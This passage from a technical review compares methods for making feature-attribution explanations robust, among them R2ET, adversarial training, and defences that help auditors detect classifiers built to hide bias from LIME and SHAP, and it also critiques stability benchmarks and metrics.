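The last term penalises the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes. R2ET estimates this matrix by comparing the gradients at two neighbouring points, so it needs only two extra backward passes per example.

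Adversarial training, the main alternative, searches for the worst nearby input and trains the model on that:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. With a typical 40-step search, each example takes at least 41 backward passes, compared with three for R2ET. This saving is large but smaller than the factor of 40 implied by *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), an earlier version of the paper. Chen and colleagues count passes but don't report training times. They also describe their objective as equivalent to a form of adversarial training, but the proof uses linear approximations and arrives at a slightly different curvature penalty.

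The gap term steadies the ranking by changing what the model relies on. R2ET has no correct ranking to train against, so each training step reinforces the order from the previous step. If debt and missed payments mattered equally, R2ET would push the lender's model to depend more on one of them, which would make the explanation steadier.

### What R2ET achieved

Chen and colleagues tested R2ET against an attacker who slightly alters an input to change how the explanation ranks its features without changing the prediction. The table gives the percentage of the top $k$ features that stayed there after the attack, with $k=8$ for the first three data sets and 50 for the others. ADHD and BP consist of brain networks. Softplus is a smooth substitute for ReLU, and "gap only" is R2ET without its curvature term.

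| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Softplus | Curvature penalty | R2ET, gap only | R2ET, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 80.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 56.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
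| ADHD | 45.5 | 59.4 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| BP | 69.4 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

The two terms together clearly beat each term alone only on ADHD. On the two image datasets, the older curvature penalty roughly matched or beat full R2ET. On the three tabular datasets, replacing ReLU with Softplus beat full R2ET, and on Bank, full R2ET did worse than ordinary training. Chen and colleagues recommend the gap-only version for data with few features. They also tested two versions that compare only the pairs of features with the closest scores, so a developer can choose among four versions.

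Thickness is better supported as a diagnostic. On COMPAS, it had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of steps an attacker needed to reorder the first pair, compared with only 0.06 for curvature. The correlation for thickness was weaker on larger inputs, falling to 0.50 on BP.

Accuracy mostly fell only slightly. Chen and colleagues state that every model they report had an AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, within about 0.02 of ordinary training. Their appendix shows a larger drop on ADHD, where full R2ET made the 26-point gain but lowered AUC from 0.766 to 0.717. A closest-pairs version kept AUC at 0.759 but preserved only 58.8% of the top features, about the same as the curvature penalty alone.

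The training made feature scores more faithful on MNIST but less faithful on Adult. Chen and colleagues removed features in order of their scores until the prediction flipped, which happens sooner when the scores are better at identifying the features that matter. On MNIST, the prediction flipped after 18% of the pixels were removed, compared with 37% for the ordinary model. On Adult, it flipped after 32% of the features were removed, compared with 24% for the ordinary model.

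A developer may not have to train a model from scratch. Chen and colleagues also retrained finished models for at most ten passes through the data. The gap-only version then preserved 100% of the top features on Adult and Bank and 97.8% on COMPAS.

The weak results for adversarial training come from a fast version, which Chen and colleagues chose because its training time was similar to R2ET's. These results don't show what a full search would achieve.

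### Ordinary adversarial training can protect explanations

Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), researchers in Karlsruhe, ran the full search in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, which compared nine defences for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM weights the activity maps of a network's last convolutional layer by their average gradients, combines them and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The researchers used small networks trained on CIFAR-10, with three models per defence. The attacks slightly changed an image to alter its explanation, its prediction or both.

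Three of the defences, PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, use ordinary adversarial training, which protects predictions but not explanations. Hahnemann and colleagues extended each of them with terms that penalise changes in the explanation, and marked these versions with an X. RAR is an earlier method of the same kind. CRC and ATEX are also designed to keep explanations stable, but they train on milder changes instead of searching for the worst one.

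The table covers attacks that keep the prediction unchanged while trying to impose an explanation the attacker chose. An explanation counts as forged if it is close enough to the attacker's choice, using a threshold based on seven people's judgements.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Forged explanations (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 99.8 | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1 | 0.3 | 91 |
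| TRADES | 79.8 | 0.3 | 96 |
| MART | 74.6 | 0.1 | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0 | 99.9 | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1 | 0.2 | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5 | 69.2 | 606 |
| RAR | 87.1 | 98.3 | 612 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 38.4 | 120 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 30.8 | 757 |

Ordinary adversarial training nearly eliminated the forgeries, and each epoch (one pass through the training data) took about a sixth as long as in the explanation-aware versions. The gap in total time is even larger for CRC and ATEX, which trained for 200 epochs, while the ordinary methods trained for ten. At these speeds, training takes about 42 hours with ATEX and about 15 minutes with PGD-AT.

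Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training is the better defence and that explanation-aware training currently adds little or nothing. X-TRADES is an exception, since it protected explanations equally well in this test and kept 88.1% accuracy, eight points more than the best ordinary method. But when the attacker also targeted the prediction, the same X-TRADES models classified only 3% of images correctly. The ordinary methods' explanations held under that attack, though the models still classified only 32–38% of images correctly.

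The failure of X-PGD-AT is odd because it was trained on the same attacks used to test it. When Hahnemann and colleagues instead trained the classifier on attacks that change the prediction, the share of forged explanations fell to between 0 and 1.6%. They leave the reason open, but one possibility is that an attack that keeps the prediction correct gives the classifier no error to learn from, so it doesn't become less sensitive to small changes.

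Batch size also confounds the comparison. The extended versions processed 1,000 images per update and the ordinary ones 128, so with 40,000 training images the extended versions made about 40 updates per epoch instead of 313. This could account for some of the smaller differences between the extended and ordinary methods. It can't explain why X-PGD-AT succeeded with one kind of attack and failed with another, since the batch size was the same in both cases.

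### Does the benefit reach other explainers?

In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues used R2ET to train models to stabilise the plain gradient, then explained those models with SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The figures are again percentages of top features preserved under attack.

| Data | SmoothGrad, ordinary model | SmoothGrad, full R2ET | Integrated Gradients, ordinary model | Integrated Gradients, full R2ET |
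|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 94.0 | 99.3 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Bank | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 84.4 |
| COMPAS | 92.9 | 99.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | 67.9 | 88.5 | 82.8 | 90.4 |
| ADHD | 39.0 | 67.2 | 56.9 | 65.8 |
| BP | 59.6 | 64.0 | 60.8 | 65.0 |

The benefit carried over to SmoothGrad on five of the six data sets, as expected since SmoothGrad averages nearby gradients, and to Integrated Gradients on four. On Adult, Integrated Gradients was less stable with all four versions of R2ET (54.0–57.3%) than with ordinary training, although Chen and colleagues write that R2ET and its variants do best with any explainer.

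R2ET controls the slopes only at the training examples, not along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. The R2ET paper's appendix extends the thickness bound to Integrated Gradients by treating the integral along the path as half the product of the input and the gradient at the input. That step fails in the earlier flat-region example, where the gradient is zero but the Integrated Gradients score is not.

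The Karlsruhe study tested a different kind of transfer, between target explanations. Models trained to resist a false explanation that marks the left half of the image as important also resisted attacks aimed at the right half, and vice versa. The attacks forged at most 1% of the explanations, so a developer doesn't have to guess which false explanation an attacker wants. Hahnemann and colleagues tested only Grad-CAM and left other explainers for later because of the computation required. Their experiments with this one fast explainer already took about 16,320 GPU hours.

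Ordinary adversarial training is arguably more general than R2ET because it uses no explainer. Bhusal and colleagues found that it made both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients steadier when they added noise to images. But it also reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

However, a second measure got worse on all three of their data sets. This measure divides the change in an attribution by the change in the model's output, so lower is better, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 2.33 to 2.55 for plain gradients. Part of this rise may be an artefact, since adversarial training also makes the output change less, which increases the ratio. Bhusal and colleagues blurred the activity maps after the network's first block, which lowered the ratio in every test, though never to the level of ordinary training. The blurring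 also reduced accuracy on ImageNette by another four points. In a study, 65 participants rated the resulting explanations as more sufficient and more trustworthy.

Other work casts doubt on a general link between robust predictions and robust explanations. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) reports CIFAR-10 results that contradict this link. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that adversarial training often makes image features easier for people to interpret but can make explanations less faithful for other types of data.

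These transfer tests cover only gradient-based explainers. Bhusal and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to LIME or SHAP, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The removal-based bounds depend on how steep the model is, whereas R2ET penalises changes in the slope and may even steepen the slopes for the top features. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive near its training examples, but LIME and SHAP also query it on masked inputs that may lie far from those examples.

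Weight decay made removal-based attributions more stable in work by Lin and colleagues, but it changed the stability of plain gradients by at most about four percentage points on the seven data sets in the R2ET experiments above. The data and measures differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a developer who retrains a model for one explainer should still test the others that users will run.

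### Who can retrain, and which model the explanation describes

Retraining requires the model's weights, suitable training data and enough computing power. A lender that built its own neural network has these. R2ET also needs gradients, so it can't help a lender that uses a random forest. An outside auditor with query access, or a firm that rents a model through an online service, can measure how much LIME's or SHAP's explanations vary but has to ask the developer to retrain the model.

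Retraining has two advantages over averaging for a developer. The extra computation happens once, during training, instead of with every explanation, and the scores describe the model that makes the decisions instead of a smoothed version of it.

But retraining changes both the model's predictions and its explanations. With TRADES, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so at least 12% of images went from a correct prediction to a wrong one. On unaltered images, the Grad-CAM maps of models with ordinary adversarial training had an average correlation of only 0.71–0.78 with the original models' maps.

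Hahnemann and colleagues count such changes against a defence, and their extended methods penalise them. They have good reason, because RAR's training objective, for example, allows a model to give every image the same explanation. But if the new model relies on different features, a faithful explanation has to change too, and forcing it to resemble the old one could make it misleading.

Retraining also can't stabilise explanations of past decisions. If a lender refused an applicant last year and has since retrained its model, the applicant still needs an explanation based on the old model. To stabilise that explanation, the lender has to use a method that leaves the old model unchanged.

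## Defences against models built to mislead explainers

Retraining steadies explanations only if the developer wants them to be accurate. Some developers may not, and it is possible to make a model look harmless to LIME and SHAP while it decides on a sensitive feature such as race. Several research groups have built defences against this one threat, some for a single explainer and some that several explainers can share. They mostly tested them on the same three data sets:

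- COMPAS, with records of 6,172 criminal defendants and race as the sensitive feature
- German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants and gender as the sensitive feature
- Communities and Crime, with 1,994 US communities and the white share of the population as the sensitive feature

In these tests, the model's real decisions depend only on the sensitive feature, so a correct explanation ranks that feature first. Most robustness experiments have no known correct explanation to check against.

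### Random instability and deliberate deception

S-LIME and GLIME change LIME's sampling to reduce random variation, but a deceptive model biases LIME's explanations in the same direction every time. In a test on recidivism data reported in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022), LIME ranked a harmless feature first for all 200 people. When a false top feature is that dominant, S-LIME's significance test would probably accept it without requiring more samples.

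Measuring faithfulness may not help either, because LIME's linear fit can accurately describe the model's outputs on LIME's own samples even when those outputs differ from the model's decisions about real people. Shrotri and colleagues point out that even an accurate measurement of this fit can't reveal the deception by itself.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, define robustness against models built to mislead explainers separately from input robustness. They measure it by counting the cases in which the explanation ranks the sensitive feature first. An explainer could do well on this measure and still give noisy scores to the other features.

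Baniecki and Biecek (2023) report in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* that researchers still disagree about whether it is more effective to repair explainers or improve models. If the developer is dishonest, an auditor can only change the explainer or check the model's answers.

### Making an explainer's samples resemble real data

The method-specific defences replace the impossible people in LIME's and SHAP's samples with more realistic ones.

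Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, did this with CTGAN, a generative network that learns to produce realistic rows of a table. Their version of LIME works in four steps:

1. Train the network on real data. One part generates artificial rows, and another part, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.
2. Generate rows for the person whose prediction needs explaining, using that person's categories, such as sex or type of offence, as a guide.
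3. Discard the rows that the discriminator rates as unrealistic.
4. Query the model on the remaining rows and fit LIME's linear model as usual.

The table shows how often each explainer ranked the sensitive feature first. The last column gives the results when the deceptive model's builder had full access to the generator.

| Data | Ordinary LIME (%) | LIME with CTGAN (%) | LIME with CTGAN, informed adversary (%) |
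|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0 | 99.9 | 84.3 |
| German Credit | 0 | 60.8 | 28.8 |
| Communities and Crime | 0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

The repair solved the problem on COMPAS, but it did not rank the sensitive feature first in most Communities and Crime explanations. An auditor who read the top 10 of 100 features would still have found it in 84% of cases, compared with 9% for ordinary LIME.

Longer lists are less informative on the smaller data sets. German Credit had nine features in this experiment, so a random ranking would put gender in the top five 56% of the time. Ordinary LIME put it there 65.6% of the time, and the repaired version 67.6%. The discriminator also matters more than Saito and colleagues' summary suggests. Without it, their method ranked the sensitive feature in the top 30 on Communities and Crime 25% of the time, compared with 36% for LIME, although they write that their method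 remained more accurate than LIME against an informed adversary.

LIME and its repaired version scored similarly on a separate measure of explanation quality. This measure is how often the model gives the same prediction to artificial cases that share the features identified as important in an explanation. The repaired version scored 73% on COMPAS and 81% on Communities and Crime, compared with 71% and 83% for LIME.

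Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja applied the same idea to LIME, SHAP and IME, which estimates Shapley values by direct sampling instead of regression. They tried three data generators and let the deceptive model's builder use them too. A generator based on random trees worked best overall. It made LIME considerably more resistant on COMPAS and German Credit but helped SHAP somewhat less, possibly because SHAP still mixes generated values with the applicant's own. IME was already fairly resistant with its ordinary samples.

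LIME again did poorly on Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja blame the strong dependence between the dataset's features. Some of these are population shares that must add up to 1, and a generator that does not follow this rule produces impossible communities. The choice of generator also matters, since one based on a neural network made LIME less resistant than its ordinary sampling did.

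The sampling repair therefore follows one principle but needs a separate implementation for each explainer. One of the three generators, for example, can't produce records similar to a given person, so Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja didn't use it with IME. For models not built to mislead, the new samples barely changed the scores of SHAP and IME but changed LIME's considerably. Preliminary tests suggest that the tree-based generator also cuts the number of samples IME needs by 30–50%.

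### Staying close to real records

A repair can also keep the samples close to real people's records without training a generator. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) propose Neighbourhood SHAP in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*. SHAP replaces withheld features with values from reference records. Neighbourhood SHAP weights each of these records by its distance from the applicant on the withheld features, using an exponential kernel like LIME's. The user must choose the distance measure and the bandwidth $\sigma$. Changing $\sigma$ requires no new queries to the model, because only the weights change.

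Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested the method on ten people from the COMPAS data with $\sigma=0.5$. The harmless feature had no effect on the explanation, and race received a larger share of the total attribution than with Kernel SHAP. They show this result in a chart without an accuracy percentage, which prevents a direct comparison with the results for LIME.

The bandwidth involves a trade-off, because a very wide one turns the method back into Kernel SHAP, while a very narrow one uses only reference records that match the applicant, including in race. Replacing the applicant's race then changes nothing, so race scores zero even if the model uses no other feature. An auditor who sets the bandwidth too low would therefore hide the bias even if the developer had not tried to. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths, which would expose this problem.

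Neighbourhood SHAP's scores also mean something different from SHAP's, because it compares a case with similar cases instead of the whole population. In a model of bicycle rentals, SHAP gave the temperature on one hot day a positive score, since warm days bring more rentals overall. Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative score, since among similarly hot days the hotter ones had slightly fewer rentals. Both scores can be correct, but a refused loan applicant who has missed payments may learn little from a comparison with close peers who have all missed payments too.

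Shrotri and colleagues' tool, CLIME, lets the user write logical rules that every LIME sample must obey. For a bank's customer data, one rule requires students to be unmarried and under 35. Someone who knows the subject has to write the rules. The tool works on discrete data, so numerical features must be binned first.

Shrotri and colleagues used a defence that needs less expertise. It allows only samples that differ in at most $h$ features from each of the three real records nearest to the person. On the recidivism data, race came first in 60% of 200 explanations with $h=2$, but the harmless feature came first almost every time with $h$ at 5 or more. For a model not built to mislead, the top features hardly changed with $h$. An auditor can therefore treat a large change as a warning, even without knowing which explanation to believe.

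### Checking the model's answers against real cases

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, check whether the model's answer to each query fits its answers about similar real people. They leave the explainer's sampling rule and scoring formula unchanged. The auditor needs real reference records and the model's decision on each, but no probabilities or access to the model's internals.

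Their scoring algorithm, KNN-CAD, finds the 15 reference records nearest to a query and divides them into those that received the same decision as the query and those that received a different one. It then calculates

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$ summarise the distances to the two groups. An empty group counts as infinitely far away. If the model approves an artificial loan applicant and also approved all 15 of the nearest real applicants, the score is 1. If it refused all 15, the score is 0, and the approval looks suspicious.

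The score is harder to interpret when the neighbours received different decisions. In their experiments, Carmichael and Scheirer summarised each group by the distance to its farthest member. Suppose 14 of the 15 neighbours received the same decision as the query. The farthest neighbour will usually be one of the 14, which makes $d_{\text{same}}$ larger than $d_{\text{other}}$ and pushes the score below 0.5, even though nearly every neighbour agrees with the query. Mean distances would remove this bias, but the score would still ignore how many neighbours are in each group.

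Two further algorithms use these scores. One of them, CAD-Detect, checks the model as a whole for concealment by comparing the scores of held-out real records with those of the explainer's samples. It measures the area between the two cumulative distributions, which is approximately the average score of the real records minus that of the samples. A large area means that the model's outputs for the explainer's samples are inconsistent with its decisions about real people.

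CAD-Defend discards every sample that scores below a threshold before LIME or SHAP uses it, then draws replacements and filters them the same way until it has enough. The threshold in the experiments is 0.75, so a sample is kept only if $d_{\text{other}}$ is at least three times $d_{\text{same}}$. Most of the remaining samples therefore probably have neighbours that all agree, which limits the damage from the scoring problem in mixed groups.

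### Why SHAP was easier to defend

The table shows the gap that CAD-Detect measured for models that used the sensitive feature openly and for models that concealed it. Carmichael and Scheirer tested two concealing models on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime.

| Data | LIME, open | LIME, concealed | SHAP, open | SHAP, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
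| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

With SHAP, any alarm threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every concealing model without a false alarm, but with LIME the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. The width of that range is about the same as the standard deviation of LIME's results over ten trials. Carmichael and Scheirer also found the range using the same models they were testing, so an auditor with a new data set wouldn't know where to set the threshold. The auditor could first train an ordinary model on the reference data and measure its gap.

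Carmichael and Scheirer attribute the difference to SHAP's more realistic samples. Even a model with nothing concealed can make odd predictions for combinations of features that no real person has, so LIME's samples produce a gap when there is no deception. Concealment from SHAP also changed more of the model's decisions on real data, with 17% changed on German Credit compared with almost none for concealment from LIME.

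CAD-Defend brought the explanations closer to the truth in all ten tests with a concealing model. Carmichael and Scheirer measured this by the rank correlation between an explanation and the features the model really used. For one concealing model on COMPAS, LIME's correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31, the same as with the open model. For SHAP on German Credit, it rose from 0.12 to 0.27. The values are low partly because all the features a model ignores are tied in the true ranking, so even a correct explanation can score well below 1.

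They also report that the defended explanations hardly differed from ordinary explanations of the open model. This evidence is weaker, because they averaged the squared differences over all features. With 100 features, an error of 0.5 in the score for race adds only 0.0025 to the average. For one of the Communities and Crime models, the reported difference for LIME was just 0.01, yet with the defence the sensitive feature ranked second more often, but not first. CAD-Detect still flagged that model.

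### What the shared defence can and cannot cover

Baniecki and Biecek link five defences to this threat, including Neighbourhood SHAP, CLIME and a version of SHAP that fills gaps with "knockoffs", artificial values that preserve the dependencies between features. Of the five, only Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's generators and Carmichael and Scheirer's filter cover both LIME and SHAP. The filter is easier to extend than the generators, because it needs only the explainer's samples and the model's outputs for them. It should work for other explainers that query a model on altered inputs, though Carmichael and Scheirer tested it only on LIME and SHAP. It doesn't apply to Integrated Gradients, which draws no such samples.

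Cleaning samples can take more queries than generating good ones. If only one LIME sample in ten survives cleaning, an explanation based on 5,000 samples takes about 50,000 queries. A generator trained on real data would waste fewer. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that queries to a commercial model can be expensive and advise auditors to send them slowly to avoid arousing suspicion. Detection needs fewer queries, since its results became consistent once it used about 1,000 of the explainer's samples.

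The filter also needs realistic reference records, which can be hard to collect. It doesn't need many, as its scores on COMPAS hardly worsened with only a tenth of the data. A model that conceals its behaviour only occasionally is a harder problem, and Carmichael and Scheirer didn't test one. The open models they tested were simple rules, so the false-alarm rate for a complicated open model is unknown.

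An auditor with real records can also examine the decisions directly. In these experiments the COMPAS model rated every African American defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk, so a table of decisions by race would have revealed the bias without an explainer. Real cases are less obvious. If race correlates with income, unequal decisions don't show which of the two the model used, and an explanation could help determine that.

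No defence of this kind can guarantee success. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that deception remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations and doesn't inspect the model itself. It concludes that such audits can still be useful but offer only limited guarantees.

### Multiplying LIME and SHAP

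A simpler general approach is to combine existing explainers, as optimised aggregation does, in the hope that the same deception won't work equally well on all of them. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They did this after noticing that, as the concealment becomes more accurate, SHAP starts to fail early but gradually, while LIME fails later but abruptly.

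They tested the product on COMPAS against concealment of varying accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1). SHLIME's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until concealment accuracy reached about 0.75. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5 and LIME at about 0.75, so SHLIME's main advantage over LIME is that it declined more slowly beyond 0.75.

Multiplying LIME and SHAP scores has drawbacks that this test doesn't measure. SHAP scores can be negative, although Chauhan and colleagues describe them as lying between 0 and 1. In the loan example, debt scores −0.162 with LIME and −0.150 with SHAP, so the product is +0.024. Income raised the applicant's score and debt lowered it, but both products are positive. A deceptive model can also hide a feature by fooling only the weaker explainer. If it drives LIME's score for race to zero, the product is zero whatever the SHAP score is, while a plain average would keep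 half of the SHAP score.

Chauhan and colleagues admit that their comparison isn't fair. They tested SHLIME against models designed to deceive LIME or SHAP, but a fair test would need a separate model designed to deceive each way of combining the two explainers. They planned to build one but found the task too large for the project. They also haven't yet tested whether SHLIME explains ordinary models as well as LIME or SHAP does.

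## What it costs to show that a fix works

Chauhan and colleagues skipped the fairest test of SHLIME because it was too much work. Such gaps are one argument for method-specific fixes, because a claim about one explainer takes fewer tests than a claim about many, and researchers are therefore more likely to finish testing it.

### Counting the tests

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (April 2026) ran four explainers on four image classifiers and three data sets in their benchmark, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS). The explainers were Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from gradients. That makes 48 combinations, and someone who repairs only LIME needs to test 12 of them.

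FASS also applies five disturbances to each image: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, extra brightness, Gaussian noise and heavy JPEG compression. It measures stability in three ways. To test a fix, a study would have to run everything with and without it.

| What the study varies | One explainer | Four explainers |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures and data sets | 12 | 48 |
| × 5 disturbances | 60 | 240 |
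| × 3 metrics | 180 | 720 |
| × with and without the fix | 360 | 1,440 |

Each row multiplies both columns by the same amount, so the saving stays at a factor of four. A researcher who repairs only LIME still needs several models, data sets and disturbances to test the fix.

Each score averages over thousands of images, so the evaluation requires far more explanations than scores. The FASS grid took about 6.4 million explanations. Running MeTFA on the whole grid, with ten noisy copies per image, would take another 64 million.

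Some explainers also need far more compute than others. Sarpong and Commey list requirements ranging from one forward and backward pass through the network for a plain gradient to $2^d$ forward passes for exact Shapley values with $d$ features. In the experiments of *AGOP-IxG* (2026), explaining one tabular test set took about 33 seconds with SHAP, 15 with LIME, 2 with Integrated Gradients and at most 0.1 with each of two simpler gradient methods. Integrated Gradients alone would take 4% of the time needed to run all five, and SHAP alone would take 66%. Testing a fix on only one explainer therefore saves a larger share of the time for someone repairing a gradient method than for someone repairing SHAP.

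The same experiments include a faithfulness test that removes the highest-scoring features, retrains the model and measures the drop in accuracy. With five explainers, five removal levels, two data sets and four random seeds, this took 200 retraining runs. Testing one explainer would have taken 40. All 200 runs took about seven hours on one GPU, so a broad test is practical for small tabular models.

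### What a shared test suite saves

A defender of general-purpose fixes can reply that the amount of testing per explainer is the same. Four separate repairs with 12 combinations each also add up to 48, and each team has to choose its own disturbances and recompute the unrepaired baselines. A shared test suite requires that work only once. If the suite stores the baselines, testing a new fix on all four explainers takes 48 new runs instead of 96. Shared settings also make results comparable, whereas papers on LIME repairs give conflicting results even for the stability of plain LIME.

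This is a good reply, though someone who repairs only LIME can use the same suite and needs just 12 new runs. The suite reduces the work of testing both approaches, but the model-agnostic one still needs four times as many runs.

Comparing more explainers can also mean testing each one less thoroughly. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explainers on eight image classifiers. To keep the number of runs manageable, they cut one faithfulness metric from its default of 100 runs per image to 20, used a single random seed, and estimated max-sensitivity from three perturbed copies per image. Max-sensitivity is supposed to find the worst nearby input, which three random copies will rarely include. A team testing one explainer could have searched more thoroughly.

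Their results also show why both kinds of study need to test a variety of models. They ranked the explainers by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between the rankings on two models was only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this disagreement is probably noise. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable explainers scored at least 0.92, so tiny differences decide their order. But some changes are too large to be noise, such as Grad-CAM's drop from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2.

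### When the prediction changes too

A shared suite also needs a shared definition of robustness, but researchers don't agree on one, or even on which pairs of inputs to compare. If a disturbance makes the model classify the input as a different object, the explanation should change too. Counting that change as instability treats a change in the model's output as a fault in the explainer.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore discard every pair in which the model's top class changes. On average, 34.5% of pairs remained after the noise and 30.9% after the rotation, but only 1.0% after JPEG compression, 0.8% after the extra brightness and 0.1% after the shift. Based on these results, they warn that without the filter, up to 99% of evaluated pairs involve changed predictions.

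That figure comes from unusually fragile predictions. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar used models trained to classify ImageNet photographs. For CIFAR-10, they enlarged the 32 × 32 images to 224 × 224 and kept the ImageNet classes. For COCO, a set of everyday scenes, they attached a new output layer and apparently never trained it. On ImageNet itself, they report that 63.3% of pairs survived.

Even these numbers are inconsistent. The highest survival rates listed for the five disturbances average about 41%, so no data set could average 63.3%. But the case for filtering doesn't depend on the exact share, and reporting it takes almost no extra computation, since the same predictions can be used for every explainer.

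The filter is also lenient. It keeps a pair even if the model's confidence falls from 95% to 40%, as long as the top class stays the same. In December 2025, Kiourti and colleagues proposed a stricter definition. Let $F_y(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class $y$, meaning the model's raw score before conversion to a probability. An input $\tilde x$ counts as similar to $x$ only if

$$\|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho \quad\text{and}\quad |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta.$$

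Their metric, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average change in the attribution over such inputs:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(\tilde x)\|_2.$$

Random noise is a poor way to find these inputs. In one of their examples, the model misclassified about half the copies with uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06. They instead train a generative network for each image to produce similar inputs.

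Kiourti and colleagues then compared explainers on well-trained and badly trained versions of the same models. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on a CIFAR-10 model with 83.9% accuracy but fourth on a version with 56.9% accuracy. OSR ranked the explainers in the same order for both versions on every data set. Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that OSR measures the explainer and not the model. The evidence is weak, because a fixed ranking unrelated to how the explainers behave would be just as consistent.

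Two inputs can also get the same output for different reasons. In the loan model with continuous inputs, an applicant with this applicant's debt and a typical payment record scores 0.50, and so does one with typical debt and a payment record halfway between typical and this applicant's. A faithful explanation must differ between the two. The limit $\rho$ should exclude such distant pairs, but the experiments set no explicit limit on distance and used a large $\delta$. The printed training objective is also puzzling, because its penalty disappears only once the logit has fallen by at least $\delta$, which pushes the generated images away from the original output.

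OSR is also slow. Training the generative network takes about three minutes for a 224 × 224 image, or about 16,000 hours for the roughly 80,000 images and four classifiers in FASS. All explainers could share the generated images, though.

### How different are two explanations?

Researchers also disagree about how to compare the two attributions. Many use top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that stay in the top $k$. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues objected in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that this measure penalizes shifts of one or two pixels so heavily that random noise looks like a strong attack. If an explanation highlights a vertical line one pixel wide and the line moves one pixel to the right, the overlap falls from 100% to zero, although a person would hardly notice the change.

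They therefore count near misses. Let $S$ and $T$ be the top $k$ pixels before and after the disturbance, and let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $S$. Their locality-sensitive metrics, called LENS, are

$$\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{|N_w(S)\cap T|}{k}.$$

The shifted line scores 100% on both LENS metrics with $w=1$. For Integrated Gradients under attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, top-$k$ overlap was about 40%, while the first LENS metric with $w=1$ was above 90%. The score for one flower photograph rose from 0.14 to 0.95 when Kamath and colleagues used $w=2$ and also forced the top pixels to spread out.

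But LENS also makes unrelated explanations look similar. The MNIST experiments compared the top 100 of 784 pixels. Two random sets of that size overlap by about 13% on average, but with $w=1$, about 70% of the pixels in one set match or touch a pixel in the other. On ImageNet, with $k=1{,}000$ and $w=3$, LENS raises the average score for two random sets from 2% to about 62%. Under random noise, it raises the score for Integrated Gradients from 26% to 71%, so most of that gain could come from the looser standard.

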